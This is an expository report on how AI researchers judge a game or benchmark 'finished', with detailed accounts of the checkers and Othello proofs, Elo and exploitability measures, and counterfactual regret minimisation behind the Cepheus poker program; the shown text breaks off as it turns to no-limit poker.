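# How AI researchers decide that a capability is finished: from checkers to language model benchmarks

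## Games as tests of AI, and the ways a test comes to an end

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) measure progress by comparing how well different programs do in a capability domain, which is a bounded kind of task such as a board game or a class of programming problems. From time to time they treat a domain as finished and turn to another, as they have with checkers, chess, Go, poker and the video game StarCraft II, and more recently with a series of tests for language models, the programs behind chatbots. The meaning of "finished" has varied. In some domains somebody proved a theorem. In others a program won a match, the best scores bunched together at the top of the scale, the test turned out to be faulty, or the sponsor lost interest.

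### Why games

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. The rules fix exactly which moves are legal and what counts as winning. The game is neither trivial nor too hard. Its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. Finally, people generally believe that playing well takes thought, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking. Shannon conceded that computer chess was perhaps of no practical importance, but hoped it would help with other problems, including routing telephone calls and translating between languages.

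Arthur Samuel, who programmed an IBM computer to learn checkers, wrote in 1959 that a good test activity should be one people already have knowledge of, so that they can check the program's learning against it. He also wanted enough people to know the game to follow what the program does and play against it. Samuel noted that many economically important problems lack the definite rules that games always have.

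A game also ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so nobody has to judge the quality of the answer. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, contrasts this with preparing a meal or falling in love, where the goals and rules are mostly implicit. Researchers can also run an experiment many thousands of times in quick succession, as *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) points out. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) mentions that games make it easier to find students and to explain a breakthrough to the public.

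Researchers still make the same arguments today. In August 2025 Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced an arena where AI models play strategy games against one another. It argued that games give a "clear, unambiguous signal of success" and, unlike a fixed list of questions, get harder as the opponent improves.

It is less clear what a win proves about anything outside the game. In *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, Allis (1994) described games as small worlds in which common sense and natural language play no part. Allis expected success in games research to yield new techniques and failure to yield a better understanding of the obstacles, but allowed that a success could be disappointing if the program won by methods that work only in that game.

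### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Fifty arithmetic problems worth one point each would be a crude benchmark. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) distinguishes benchmarks from milestones, which it describes as narrowly defined problems at the edge of what current systems can do. Beating a world champion is an example of a milestone.

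A game has perfect information if every player can see everything that bears on the next move, as in chess. Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player sees the other's pieces, has imperfect information, and so does poker. Real decisions are more like poker in this respect, and *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, by Kelly, gives this as the reason for adding poker and the party game Werewolf to Google's arena.

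The game-theoretic value of a game is its result when no player makes a mistake. For tic-tac-toe it is a draw. Shannon noted that every chess position must have such a value, because chess involves no chance or hidden information. Either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw. Knowing that a value exists is different from knowing what it is, and one can learn something about the value without learning how to play. Shannon's example is chess with one extra rule, that a player may pass. White plays a winning first move if there is one. Otherwise White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the same position and has no winning move either. White can therefore always get at least a draw, though the argument doesn't show which moves achieve it.

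Game-tree search is a method of choosing a move by looking ahead. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and so on as far as time allows; it scores the positions at the end and works backwards, on the assumption that each side picks what is best for itself. In Shannon's small illustration White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Once Black has chosen the best reply, White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6 to White, so White plays the first. A search to the very end of the game would settle the value of chess, but the numbers rule it out. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, a move and its reply give roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of forty such pairs gives 10¹²⁰ variations. At a million variations a second, Shannon reckoned, the first move would take over 10⁹⁰ years. (The division in fact gives about 10¹⁰⁶.)

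In self-play, a system learns by playing games against copies of itself. A tic-tac-toe program might start with random moves, play itself ten thousand times, and after each game make the winner's moves a little more likely. Samuel's checkers program could already play both sides, which Samuel found especially useful in the early stages of learning.

A system's average-case performance is how well it does against typical opponents or inputs, and its worst-case performance is how well it does against those chosen to defeat it. Suppose casual players of rock-paper-scissors throw rock 40 percent of the time, and paper and scissors 30 percent each. A program that always throws paper wins 40 percent of its games against them and loses 30 percent, but it loses every game to an opponent who always throws scissors. A program that picks each throw at random, with equal odds, breaks even on average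 against any opponent. The standard measure of worst-case performance is exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses on average to the opponent best suited to beat it. If each game is worth one point, the always-paper program has an exploitability of 1 and the random program 0. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against a fixed set of opponents can reward programs like the always-paper one.

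### What a rating measures

Chess players compare their strength by Elo ratings, which take their name from the physicist Arpad Elo. Plaat puts a beginner at around 800 and a professional at around 2400. If one player's rating is d points above another's, then that player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 200 rating points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains that a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. The number 400 is used for convenience. According to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), the US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of one class of player, and using twice that number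 gives a player with a one-class lead an expected score of very nearly 75 percent.

Ratings have limits that matter once programs become very strong. They come entirely from results against other players. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) observes that they therefore give only a relative ranking, and that the order can change with the pool of opponents. If one side wins every game, no finite rating difference d satisfies the formula. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, calls the difference indeterminate and enters a notional 800 points. Matches against people therefore cannot show how far ahead of them a program is once it wins every game. A rating is also an average, so a score of 76 out of 100 could include 24 losses to the same trick.

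Exploitability reveals that such a trick exists, but not how hard it is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to the opponent best suited to beat them, so they have the same exploitability, even though the first is clearly the better player. Timbers and colleagues therefore also consider how much training an opponent needs to find the winning line.

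### Five verdicts

When researchers declare a domain finished, they are giving one of five verdicts, and the evidence behind them differs in kind.

- Solved: somebody has established the game-theoretic value from the starting position, along with a strategy that secures it. This needs a proof, which may consist largely of computation.
- Superhuman: the system is stronger than the best human players under stated conditions. The evidence is matches, enough of them to make luck an unlikely explanation.
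- Saturated: the best systems score near a benchmark's ceiling, and nobody can reliably tell them apart. Showing this takes score statistics, that is, the scores together with their margins of error.
- Withdrawn as defective: the tasks, the answers or the scoring rule turn out to be faulty, so the scores are no longer a sound measure of the ability. Somebody has to audit the benchmark to find this out.
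- Abandoned: the people who do the work, or who pay for it, stop. No evidence about the system's ability is necessary.

Allis distinguishes three grades of "solved". A game is ultra-weakly solved when only the value of the starting position is known. Hex is an example, because a proof shows that the first player can win on any standard board but doesn't supply a strategy. A game is weakly solved when there is also a strategy that secures that value from the start, and strongly solved when the same holds for every legal position, as in tic-tac-toe. Allis calls a game solved only if it is at least weakly solved and the strategy runs on reasonable resources. Without the limit on resources, chess would already count as solved, since a full search of the game tree would in principle provide a strategy.

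Language model researchers use the word "solved" more loosely. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) says that a task can be considered "solved" once a valid benchmark for it is saturated. This use of the word doesn't require a proof, and high scores on a sample of tasks don't establish how models do on the rest. The paper also distinguishes saturation from human parity, since several models may pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another.

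Whether a program counts as "superhuman" depends heavily on the stated conditions of the match. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan and Togelius, 2019) argues that there is no completely fair way to compare a human and a program at a game. A claim of superiority is therefore only as informative as the description of the match that comes with it, such as how long each side had to think and in what form the program received the position. *BetterBench* (2024), a general audit, assesses 24 benchmarks against 46 quality criteria. Systems tested on a benchmark found to be defective may be better or worse than their scores.

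A system can earn one of these verdicts and fail another. An imaginary board game called Ferry, which has perfect information and is a draw with correct play, shows how. A program named Anchor follows a proven strategy that never loses from the starting position, so Ferry is weakly solved. But the strategy always plays for a draw, even when an opponent's blunder offers a win. (Allis makes this point about tic-tac-toe, where a weak solution only has to secure the draw.) Against a hundred club players, Anchor draws every game and scores 50 points. The human champion beats 80 of the same players and draws with the other 20, scoring 90. By the Elo formula, the champion is about 380 points above Anchor, despite never being able to beat it. A second program, Gambit, learned Ferry by self-play and wins 95 games out of 100 against the champion, so it is superhuman. If an amateur then finds a sequence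 of nine moves that defeats Gambit every time, Gambit is still superhuman on its match record, but it does not play a solution to Ferry.

### Measurement debt

When work on a system stops, some questions about its ability are always still open. Many of them do no harm, because anyone with a copy of the program can answer them just as easily later. Others become harder to answer once the team has dispersed and the hardware is gone. In this report, "measurement debt" refers to this second group.

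Often nobody has searched for the system's worst case. Calculating exploitability exactly requires a pass through the whole game tree, which Timbers and colleagues describe as barely feasible for a two-player form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points and out of reach for Go, with about 10¹⁷⁰. In practice, researchers can instead train an adversary, a program meant to beat one particular system rather than to play well in general. If the adversary wins, it has found a real weakness, but if it fails, a better adversary might still succeed. The result therefore gives only a lower bound on the system's exploitability. Training an adversary also requires enough access to the system to play a great many games against it.

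Outsiders often lack access to a system because its developers never released it. They can still study the published games, or build a similar system and test that. Even Timbers and colleagues, most of whom were at DeepMind, tested a version of AlphaZero (DeepMind's self-taught player of chess, shogi and Go) that they had trained separately for the purpose. Their findings apply directly to that version and only by inference to the original.

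A match similarly shows a program's strength only under the conditions tested. It fixes the time limit, the hardware and the exact rules, so without further testing researchers can only guess how strong the program would be with a tenth of the computing power or from an unusual starting position.

A last common problem is that nobody understands why the system plays well. Plaat, in a text whose preface dates from 2020, writes that experiment and engineering drove many of the best-known advances in game-playing programs. The recent ones used deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and reward, and Plaat writes that a comprehensive theory of this method was still future work. Shannon wanted to use games as a way into other problems, but without some account of why a method succeeds at a game, it is hard to say which other problems it will help solve. Another win at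 the same game does not help to decide whether the program has succeeded in the disappointing way that Allis described.

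## Solved by proof: checkers

In July 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and a team at the University of Alberta announced a proof that checkers is a draw when neither side makes a mistake. People had declared the game finished once before, some forty-five years earlier, based on a program's victory in a single game.

### One game against Robert Nealey

Arthur Samuel's program played Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, in 1962 (some accounts say 1963). IBM described Nealey as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reprints Schaeffer's account of the affair, says that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966. The game was level until Nealey's sixteenth move, which gave the program a king (a piece that can also move backwards) for nothing. In his notes, Samuel praised the program's twenty-fifth move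 as a masterstroke. Schaeffer found that it was a terrible blunder and that Nealey could still have drawn, but he missed the chance.

The program's later results were much worse. Nealey won a rematch by mail the following year, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. Schaeffer and Lake report in *Solving the Game of Checkers* (1996) that Samuel apologised in private letters for the misunderstanding and admitted he had no idea how to make the program good enough to compete with the world champion.

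Journalists and popular writers repeated the story of the win anyway. In 1979 *Omni* magazine told its readers that computers had become unbeatable at checkers several years earlier. Researchers switched to chess and, by Schaeffer's account, largely ignored checkers for over 25 years. In 1992 Schaeffer asked a member of Canada's main science funding agency why it had turned down a proposal for AI research on checkers. The reply began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" Schaeffer had a personal stake in this account, and some work on checkers did continue. A group at Duke University built a program in the 1970s that beat a grandmaster in an informal game. Still, the mistaken belief that checkers was solved seems to have lost researchers at least one grant.

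### Chinook and Marion Tinsley

Schaeffer's team began work on a program named Chinook in 1989. A year later it finished the US championship undefeated, in second place behind the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley had lost only a handful of games since 1950. Second place earned Chinook a title match, but the American and English federations refused to let a computer play for a human championship. Tinsley resigned the title and agreed to play Chinook, and the federations then created a separate man-machine title. In London in 1992, Tinsley won four games and Chinook two, with 33 draws. They played a rematch in Boston in August 1994, but Tinsley withdrew because of ill health after six draws. Doctors diagnosed cancer a few days later, and he died in April 1995.

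Chinook became champion by forfeit. It drew its next match, against the grandmaster Don Lafferty, and won another against him with one win, no losses and 31 draws. By 1996, according to the University of Alberta's summary of the project, it was much stronger than any human, and the team retired it.

None of this showed whether Chinook would have beaten Tinsley in 1994. Top players draw so often at checkers that even a long match is weak evidence, and after Tinsley's death the two could not play again. A proof offered a way to compare computers with humans without a match. If checkers is a draw, a perfect program never loses, whereas even Tinsley occasionally did. The team argued that solving the game would establish once and for all that computers are better than fallible humans, which is true if "better" means never losing. But the Chinook of 1994 was not perfect, so a proof could not show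 whether it was stronger than Tinsley, and that question is still open.

### What counts as a solution

Schaeffer and Lake wrote that checkers could be solved publicly, practically or provably. Samuel's program had solved it publicly, meaning that the press believed it was solved. In their view, Chinook had solved it practically, having lost only one of its last 242 games against the strongest players. The team used Allis's three grades for provable solutions. Hex on large boards is only ultra-weakly solved. Go-Moku, a five-in-a-row game, is weakly solved because a program can demonstrate the first player's win from the start. Awari, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, is strongly solved because the result of every position is known.

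Schaeffer and Lake added a grade called ultra-strongly solved, which also requires a way to choose the moves most likely to cause a fallible opponent to make a mistake. The 2007 proof is a weak solution. Its strategy has an exploitability of zero from the standard starting position, because no opponent can beat it from there.

### Working backwards from the end

There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to place checkers pieces on the board, though some can't occur in a game. The team worked backwards from the end of the game and forwards from the start until the two computations met.

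The backward method, called retrograde analysis, begins with positions in which a player has already lost because they have no pieces or no legal moves. A position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. The computer applies these two rules repeatedly until it can label no more positions. The remaining positions are draws, since neither side can force a win. Captures reduce the number of pieces, so the team could finish the 120 one-piece positions first, then the 6,972 with two pieces, and so on.

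The resulting tables, or endgame databases, covered all positions with eight or fewer pieces by 1996, after seven years of work. Schaeffer suspended the project in 1997 because, according to IEEE Spectrum, he judged that the available computers lacked the power and memory to go further. When the team resumed in 2001, it computed the eight-piece databases in a month. The pause had not made the work harder to resume, because the rules of checkers had stayed the same, computers had become much faster, and Schaeffer was still there to continue. In 2005 the databases reached ten pieces, and a single lookup could settle endgames that people had analysed for a century. They covered 39 trillion positions, which the team compressed into 237 gigabytes.

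The checkers proof starts from the beginning of the game, and the answer can be looked up once ten pieces remain. Live Science's *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* incorrectly said that "weakly solved" meant the result was calculated from ten pieces and not from the beginning.

### Working forwards from the start

The databases contain only about one in thirteen million of the positions on the full board. To connect them to the starting position, the team wrote a program called the proof-tree manager, which recorded the moves and replies examined so far and chose what to examine next. *Solving Checkers*, by Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, describes how it worked in 2005, when they had solved their first opening. They gave the manager a line of play that human experts considered best for both sides, and it settled the positions in that line one at a time, working back from the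 last towards the start. At each step it sent batches of positions to a group of computers, which averaged about fifty in the final year.

Each computer ran two solvers. The first, Chinook, searched a position for about 15 seconds, usually 17 to 23 moves deep (counting each player's moves separately), and estimated who was ahead. Occasionally it proved that the position was a win or loss. If it didn't, the second solver had about 100 seconds to look for a proof.

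This second solver used proof numbers, which measure how much work remains to prove a claim. Suppose the claim is that Black can win. If it is Black's turn and there are two moves, one leaving at least 3 positions to settle and the other at least 8, the proof number is 3, because Black needs only one winning move. If it is White's turn, the proof number is 11, because Black has to win against both moves. The solver works next on the part of the tree with the least work left.

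The manager also postponed work that might be unnecessary. For the first opening, it initially treated a position as a likely win if Chinook's estimate put one side ahead by more than 1.25 checkers, and it used these likely results to complete a provisional proof. It then raised the threshold by a twentieth of a checker at a time, reexamining the positions that no longer met it, until no likely wins or losses were left. Most of the effort went into turning likely results into proven ones, even in positions that human experts considered decided. A player who is clearly losing can delay the end by giving away pieces, and the proof has to cover those moves too. This is a large part of why solving a game provably takes more work than solving it practically.

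### An example: the opening 09-13

The proof often needs only a bound on a position's value, such as "at least a draw", which saves work. One example is the opening 09-13, in which Black, who moves first, advances a piece from square 9 to square 13.

White has seven replies to 09-13. After one of them, 22-17, the rules force Black to capture, and the solvers established that the resulting position is a draw. Black can therefore get at most a draw from 09-13, and would get less only if one of White's other six replies wins. To rule that out, the team had to find just one Black answer to each of the six that secures at least a draw. A better answer for Black would not change the result, because White could play 22-17 instead. The value of 09-13 is therefore exactly a draw, and the proof can ignore Black's other answers to the six replies. Alpha-beta search, the standard method in game-playing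 programs, cuts branches in this way throughout the tree.

The team then had to show that none of Black's other six first moves wins, which requires only one good White reply to each. For five of the six, the chosen reply forces Black to capture, so there was only one continuation to examine. Against 12-16, the reply 23-19 would also have left a single continuation, but human analysts believed it led to a win for Black. The team used 24-19 instead and examined all seven of Black's answers. This makes 7 + 5 + 7 = 19 openings in total, out of roughly 300 possible three-move sequences.

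The stored tree contains about 10⁷ positions, and each required searching about 10⁷ more. The forward search therefore covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or about one in five million of the 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions in checkers.

### Whether an error could overturn the result

A computation that runs on many machines for years may well contain mistakes, so the team verified its results, ran consistency checks and had some of the computations independently verified. It also compared the main lines of play with published human analysis and found errors only in the human analysis.

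The team also argued that any remaining error would probably leave the conclusion intact. A wrong value for a position 40 moves from the start would affect the result of the whole game only if it changed the value of every position on the way back. The team called the probability of this "vanishingly small".

The argument is reasonable for a single error, though the probability depends on how often a player has an alternative. Suppose the proof counts a position as a draw when Black actually loses it. Of the 40 moves leading there, 20 are Black's. If each of those has an independent 50 percent chance of being Black's only safe move, the probability that Black has no safe alternative at any of the 20 moves is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If the chance is 90 percent each time, the probability is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Checkers has a forced-capture rule that often leaves only one legal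 move, so on some lines the true probability could be closer to 12 percent.

The calculation also supports only the claim that checkers is a draw, not the claim that the program is unbeatable. The proof needs just one safe move for Black at each turn. If one of those moves leads to a mislabelled position, an opponent who knows about it can go there and win every time, even though checkers would probably still be a draw.

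One programming mistake can affect a great many positions in the same way, but the team's argument about probability assumes an error in only one. After the 1992 match, the team found mistakes in some of Chinook's endgame databases, and the result of the first game against Tinsley had depended on the wrong values. The checks are therefore better evidence for the proof's result than the argument about probability. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* noted that the proof was freely available for others to verify. However, the team stored only the top of the tree, because the whole tree would have taken many tens of terabytes. Anyone who follows a line beyond the stored part has to run the solver again, which takes about two minutes per search.

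### What the proof leaves out

The proof doesn't give the value of most checkers positions. A database that strongly solved the game would need an entry for each of the 5 × 10²⁰ positions. The team estimated that even with excellent compression it would take up about 10¹⁸ bytes, four million times the size of the ten-piece databases.

Tournament players consider the standard starting position boring, so they begin with a randomly chosen three-move opening. In the 1990s, they chose from a list of 144. The 19 openings in the proof are enough to settle the result from the standard position. But a random opening can include moves that the proven strategy would never make, and the proof then guarantees nothing about the rest of the game.

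The strategy may also fail to win after an opponent's mistake, because the proof tree shows how to draw but may not show how to win. The databases help once ten pieces are left, but they record only whether a position is won, lost or drawn, not how many moves a win takes. Another researcher found a ten-piece position where the forced win takes 279 moves. A program relying only on the databases could move from one won position to another without finishing the game.

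### Othello

Schaeffer's team expected Othello to be the next popular game to be solved. Sixteen years later, Takizawa announced in *Othello is Solved* (2023) that Othello, like checkers, is a draw. Players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. There are about 10²⁸ possible positions, far more than in checkers, but the board fills up after at most 60 placements. An existing program, Edax, could search exactly to the end of the game from positions with 36 empty squares, so Takizawa didn't need endgame databases.

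Takizawa first listed the nearly three million positions that can occur with 50 squares empty and had Edax estimate the value of each. From these Takizawa chose 2,587 whose estimated values, if correct, would together prove that the game is a draw. To confirm the estimates, Takizawa had Edax solve 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. Whenever an exact result differed from its estimate, the procedure used the new result to identify more positions to solve, until none were left. The searches covered about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, which would take one 4 GHz processor core about a thousand years at the speed Takizawa gives for Edax. As with checkers, much of the work went into positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead, and Takizawa concluded that a solution must include them.

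The announcement drew some objections in *Othello is solved (weakly)*, a forum thread the user ernest started in 2023. One participant didn't understand the word "weakly" because, in their view, a game is either solved or it isn't. Another, John Kominek, worried that Takizawa's modified version of Edax might still use shortcuts acceptable in ordinary play but not in a proof. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, read the modified code and approved it. He explained that the change affects only the preliminary, shallower searches, and that Edax already turns off its risky shortcuts in the final search.

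A more serious difficulty is Allis's condition that the strategy must run on reasonable resources. Takizawa concedes that the result is "just above the criteria" for a weak solution. The never-losing player looks up its moves in a table while more than 36 squares are empty, then relies on Edax. Edax takes about 20 seconds on average to solve a position with 36 empty squares on a 4 GHz core, but far longer for some borderline positions. Takizawa argues that personal computers keep improving and that somebody could add a larger table of precomputed moves. The checkers program also has to recompute parts of its proof, so it would be inconsistent to accept checkers as solved and reject Othello for that reason alone, although the two differ in how long an opponent may have to wait.

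Takizawa's program, like the checkers strategy, does not always take advantage of a blunder. In 2023 Takizawa proposed the name "semi-strong solving" for a standard that would require this. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024; final version November 2026) defines it precisely. The solution must give the exact value of every position that can arise when one player always follows a fixed choice of best move and the opponent may play anything. It must also give that player's best move whenever it is their turn, and do all this for both colours. On a 6 × 6 Othello board, the main search for a weak solution examined 1.3 billion positions, and the semi-strong solution needed 43 billion, about 32 times as many. An attempt to list every reachable position, as a strong solution would require, had passed four trillion when storage ran out, with only 25 of the 36 squares filled.

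### After the proof

Players had largely expected both results. Checkers grandmasters had believed for decades that the game was a draw. Yamana (2024) explains in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, published in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, that Othello players had also assumed their game was a draw. Yamana doubts that the proof will change how they play, since people can't memorise all the best moves. The Checker Maven's *Checkers Has Been Solved* (2007), written for checkers players, called the Alberta proof a monumental achievement. It added that anyone with a very powerful computer, an enormous database and some sophisticated code could now draw every game.

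The Alberta team reported that a bioinformatics company had adopted its methods for searching very large data sets. The team thought a strong solution of checkers was unlikely any time soon. The University of Alberta's *Project Milestones* ends with the 2007 proof. By then the university's researchers were already working on poker. *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007), the press release that announced the result, said their program would play professionals later that month.

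## Solved to within a tolerance: poker

In January 2015 three researchers at the University of Alberta and an independent programmer announced that they had solved a form of poker. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, by Bowling, Burch and colleagues, used Allis's categories, as the checkers team had, but described the game as "essentially weakly solved". They added "essentially" because a perfect opponent could still beat their strategy by a tiny margin, so they had to decide how small a margin was small enough. Within four years other programs had beaten professionals at the more popular no-limit form of the game, for which nobody could calculate the margin.

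### A strategy that nobody can beat

In heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards then appear face up in stages. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. In the limit version, the rules fix the size of every bet. Before the cards are dealt, one player puts in a forced bet, the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. Researchers measure results, including all those below, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Someone who always folds loses 1,000 and 500 on alternate hands, or 750 on average. A professional hopes to win at least 50 from a weaker player.

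A player who bets only with good cards shows opponents when their hand is strong, so a good strategy has to bluff unpredictably. It does this by assigning a probability to each action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of such strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better on average by changing only their own strategy.

Suppose Ann and Bob play rock-paper-scissors for one point a game, and Ann plays rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each. If Bob always plays paper, he gains 0.1 points a game on average. Always playing rock would earn him nothing, and always playing scissors would lose him 0.1. Ann's exploitability is therefore 0.1, and her strategy can't be part of an equilibrium. If both of them choose each throw a third of the time, switching to any other strategy would still earn zero on average, so neither has a reason to change.

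Rock-paper-scissors and heads-up poker are zero-sum games, meaning that one player's winnings are the other's losses. If Ann and Bob both play equilibrium strategies in a two-player game of this kind, Bob can't gain by switching to another strategy, and anything he loses by switching goes to Ann. Ann's strategy therefore earns at least the game-theoretic value against any opponent, and its exploitability is zero. In poker this value is an average over many deals, and it differs from zero in each seat because one player has the advantage of position, so researchers measure a poker strategy's exploitability from that value, not from zero.

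### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Researchers find approximate equilibria in poker mainly with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a form of self-play introduced in 2007. An action's regret is a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the strategy in use.

Suppose Bob starts by playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, while Ann plays 40 percent rock, 30 percent paper and 30 percent scissors. Bob earns zero on average, so his regret is 0 for rock, +0.1 for paper and −0.1 for scissors. Under regret matching, he plays each action in the next round in proportion to its positive regret, so he plays only paper. Ann shifts to 30 percent rock, 30 percent paper and 40 percent scissors. Paper now loses 0.1 on average, whereas rock would have earned 0.1 and scissors nothing. Bob subtracts his own result from what each action would have earned and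 adds these new regrets to the old ones, which gives totals of 0.2 for rock, 0.1 for paper and 0 for scissors. He then plays rock two-thirds of the time and paper one-third.

Poker requires the same bookkeeping at every information set. An information set is everything the acting player can see at one point in a hand: their own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far. It covers all the situations that differ only in the opponent's cards. One iteration of CFR goes as follows.

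1. At each information set, the program calculates what each action would earn on average against the opponent's current strategy, and what the player's current mix of actions earns.
2. It weights both figures by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to that point, leaving out the player's own choices. This is the counterfactual part. *OpenHoldem*, a 2020 proposal for a poker benchmark, describes the result as the payoff a player would expect (*OpenHoldem*, 2020) when trying to reach that point.
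3. It adds the difference between the two figures to the action's regret.
4. It sets new probabilities in proportion to the positive regrets, or equal ones if no regret is positive.

After many iterations the program averages each player's strategies, because the current strategies may keep cycling, as from paper to scissors to rock. *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (2016) states that if neither player's regret per iteration exceeds ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching away from its average strategy.

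Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, made a small change to the third step. In CFR+, a regret that would fall below zero returns to zero:

new regret = max(old regret + value of the action − value of the current mix, 0)

In the example, scissors would start the second round at 0 instead of −0.1 and finish it at 0.1. Bob would then play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. If an action did badly early on, ordinary CFR doesn't try it again until its negative total has risen above zero, while CFR+ tries it as soon as it proves useful. CFR+ also updates the players in turn and gives later iterations more weight in the average. In Tammelin's tests on a one-card poker game, it converged more than ten times faster than CFR. A year later, *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) proved that the method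 is sound and described the full computation.

### Cepheus

Limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, or 1.38 × 10¹³ once equivalent ones are merged. Even the smaller number is several hundred times that of the largest game anyone had solved with CFR. Storing the strategy and the regrets would have taken 262 terabytes, which the team compressed to about 11. The team split the game into 110,565 parts and distributed them over 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. They ran 1,579 iterations of about an hour each over 68.5 days, using 900 core-years of computing.

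The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986. The team could calculate this figure because researchers had found a fast way in 2011 to compute the best possible reply to a limit hold'em strategy. The team has so far established only that the game's value to the dealer is between 87.7 and 89.7, whereas checkers is known to be exactly a draw.

To decide whether 0.986 was small enough, Bowling and colleagues imagined someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, using the perfect counter-strategy and never making a mistake. That comes to 61.32 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, and a normally distributed total falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its expected value one time in twenty. The threshold is therefore

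1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

or roughly 1 in the usual unit. Cepheus is just below it.

### Whether a lifetime of play is a good standard

The team's definition requires that a lifetime of play not be enough to distinguish the strategy from an exact solution with 95 percent confidence, but the threshold is a little too generous for that. At an exploitability of 0.986, the ideal opponent expects to win about 60,500 big blinds over a lifetime, with a standard deviation of about 39,200. Winnings above 64,200 would be statistically significant, and the opponent would exceed that total in about 46 percent of lifetimes. The 5 percent implied by the confidence level is roughly the chance that the opponent ends up behind. The exploitability would have to be close to zero for the chance of a significant result to be only 5 percent.

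The standard also depends on how much luck a game involves. Results vary far more in no-limit hold'em than in limit, with a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds per hand, judging by the DeepStack match described below. A no-limit strategy could therefore have an exploitability of about 5 thousandths of a big blind per hand and still meet the same standard of a lifetime's play. Using one human lifetime is also arbitrary, because the opponent could be a computer or a hundred people who pool their results. For those hundred people, the threshold would fall to a tenth of its value for one person.

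These objections affect the label more than the result. The team calculated the 0.986 against the strongest possible opponent, so no player or future program can win more than that on average, however many hands they play. A player who always folds loses about 760 times as much. Anyone who wants a stricter tolerance can run more iterations and measure again. "No human could tell" would be a poor standard if the evidence were a series of matches, because playing fewer matches would make it easier to meet. Here it only sets a cut-off for a number that the team had already calculated.

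The solution is still a weak one. Bowling and colleagues point out that a strong solution isn't well defined for poker, since the value of a position mid-hand depends on how the players got there. Cepheus also doesn't adapt its play to exploit an opponent's habits, but unlike the checkers strategy, it still profits from many mistakes. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) report on two years of games against visitors to the program's website in an extended version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*. They sorted 821 frequent players by their results in half of their games and scored them on the other half, so that lucky streaks wouldn't count as skill. Cepheus beat the best fifth by 87.

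The extended version also compares earlier limit programs by their exploitability and by how much they lose to Cepheus in direct play.

| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris (2008) | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean (2009) | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean (2010) | 135.4 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean (2011) | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus (2014) | 0.986 | 0 |

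Polaris narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008, even though the right opponent could have won 235 a hand from it, nearly five times what a professional hopes to win. The 2009 version of Hyperborean did better against Cepheus than Polaris did, but was almost twice as exploitable. So even a nearly perfect player may win very little from a program with a large weakness, because it doesn't play to exploit that weakness.

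### How much the no-limit programs could lose

In no-limit hold'em a player can bet any amount up to all their chips, which raises the number of decision points to more than 10¹⁶⁰. No computer can go through them all. Until 2016 the leading programs solved a much smaller version of the game, which grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes, and then used that solution in the real game. If an opponent bet $101, the program might respond as if the bet were $100.

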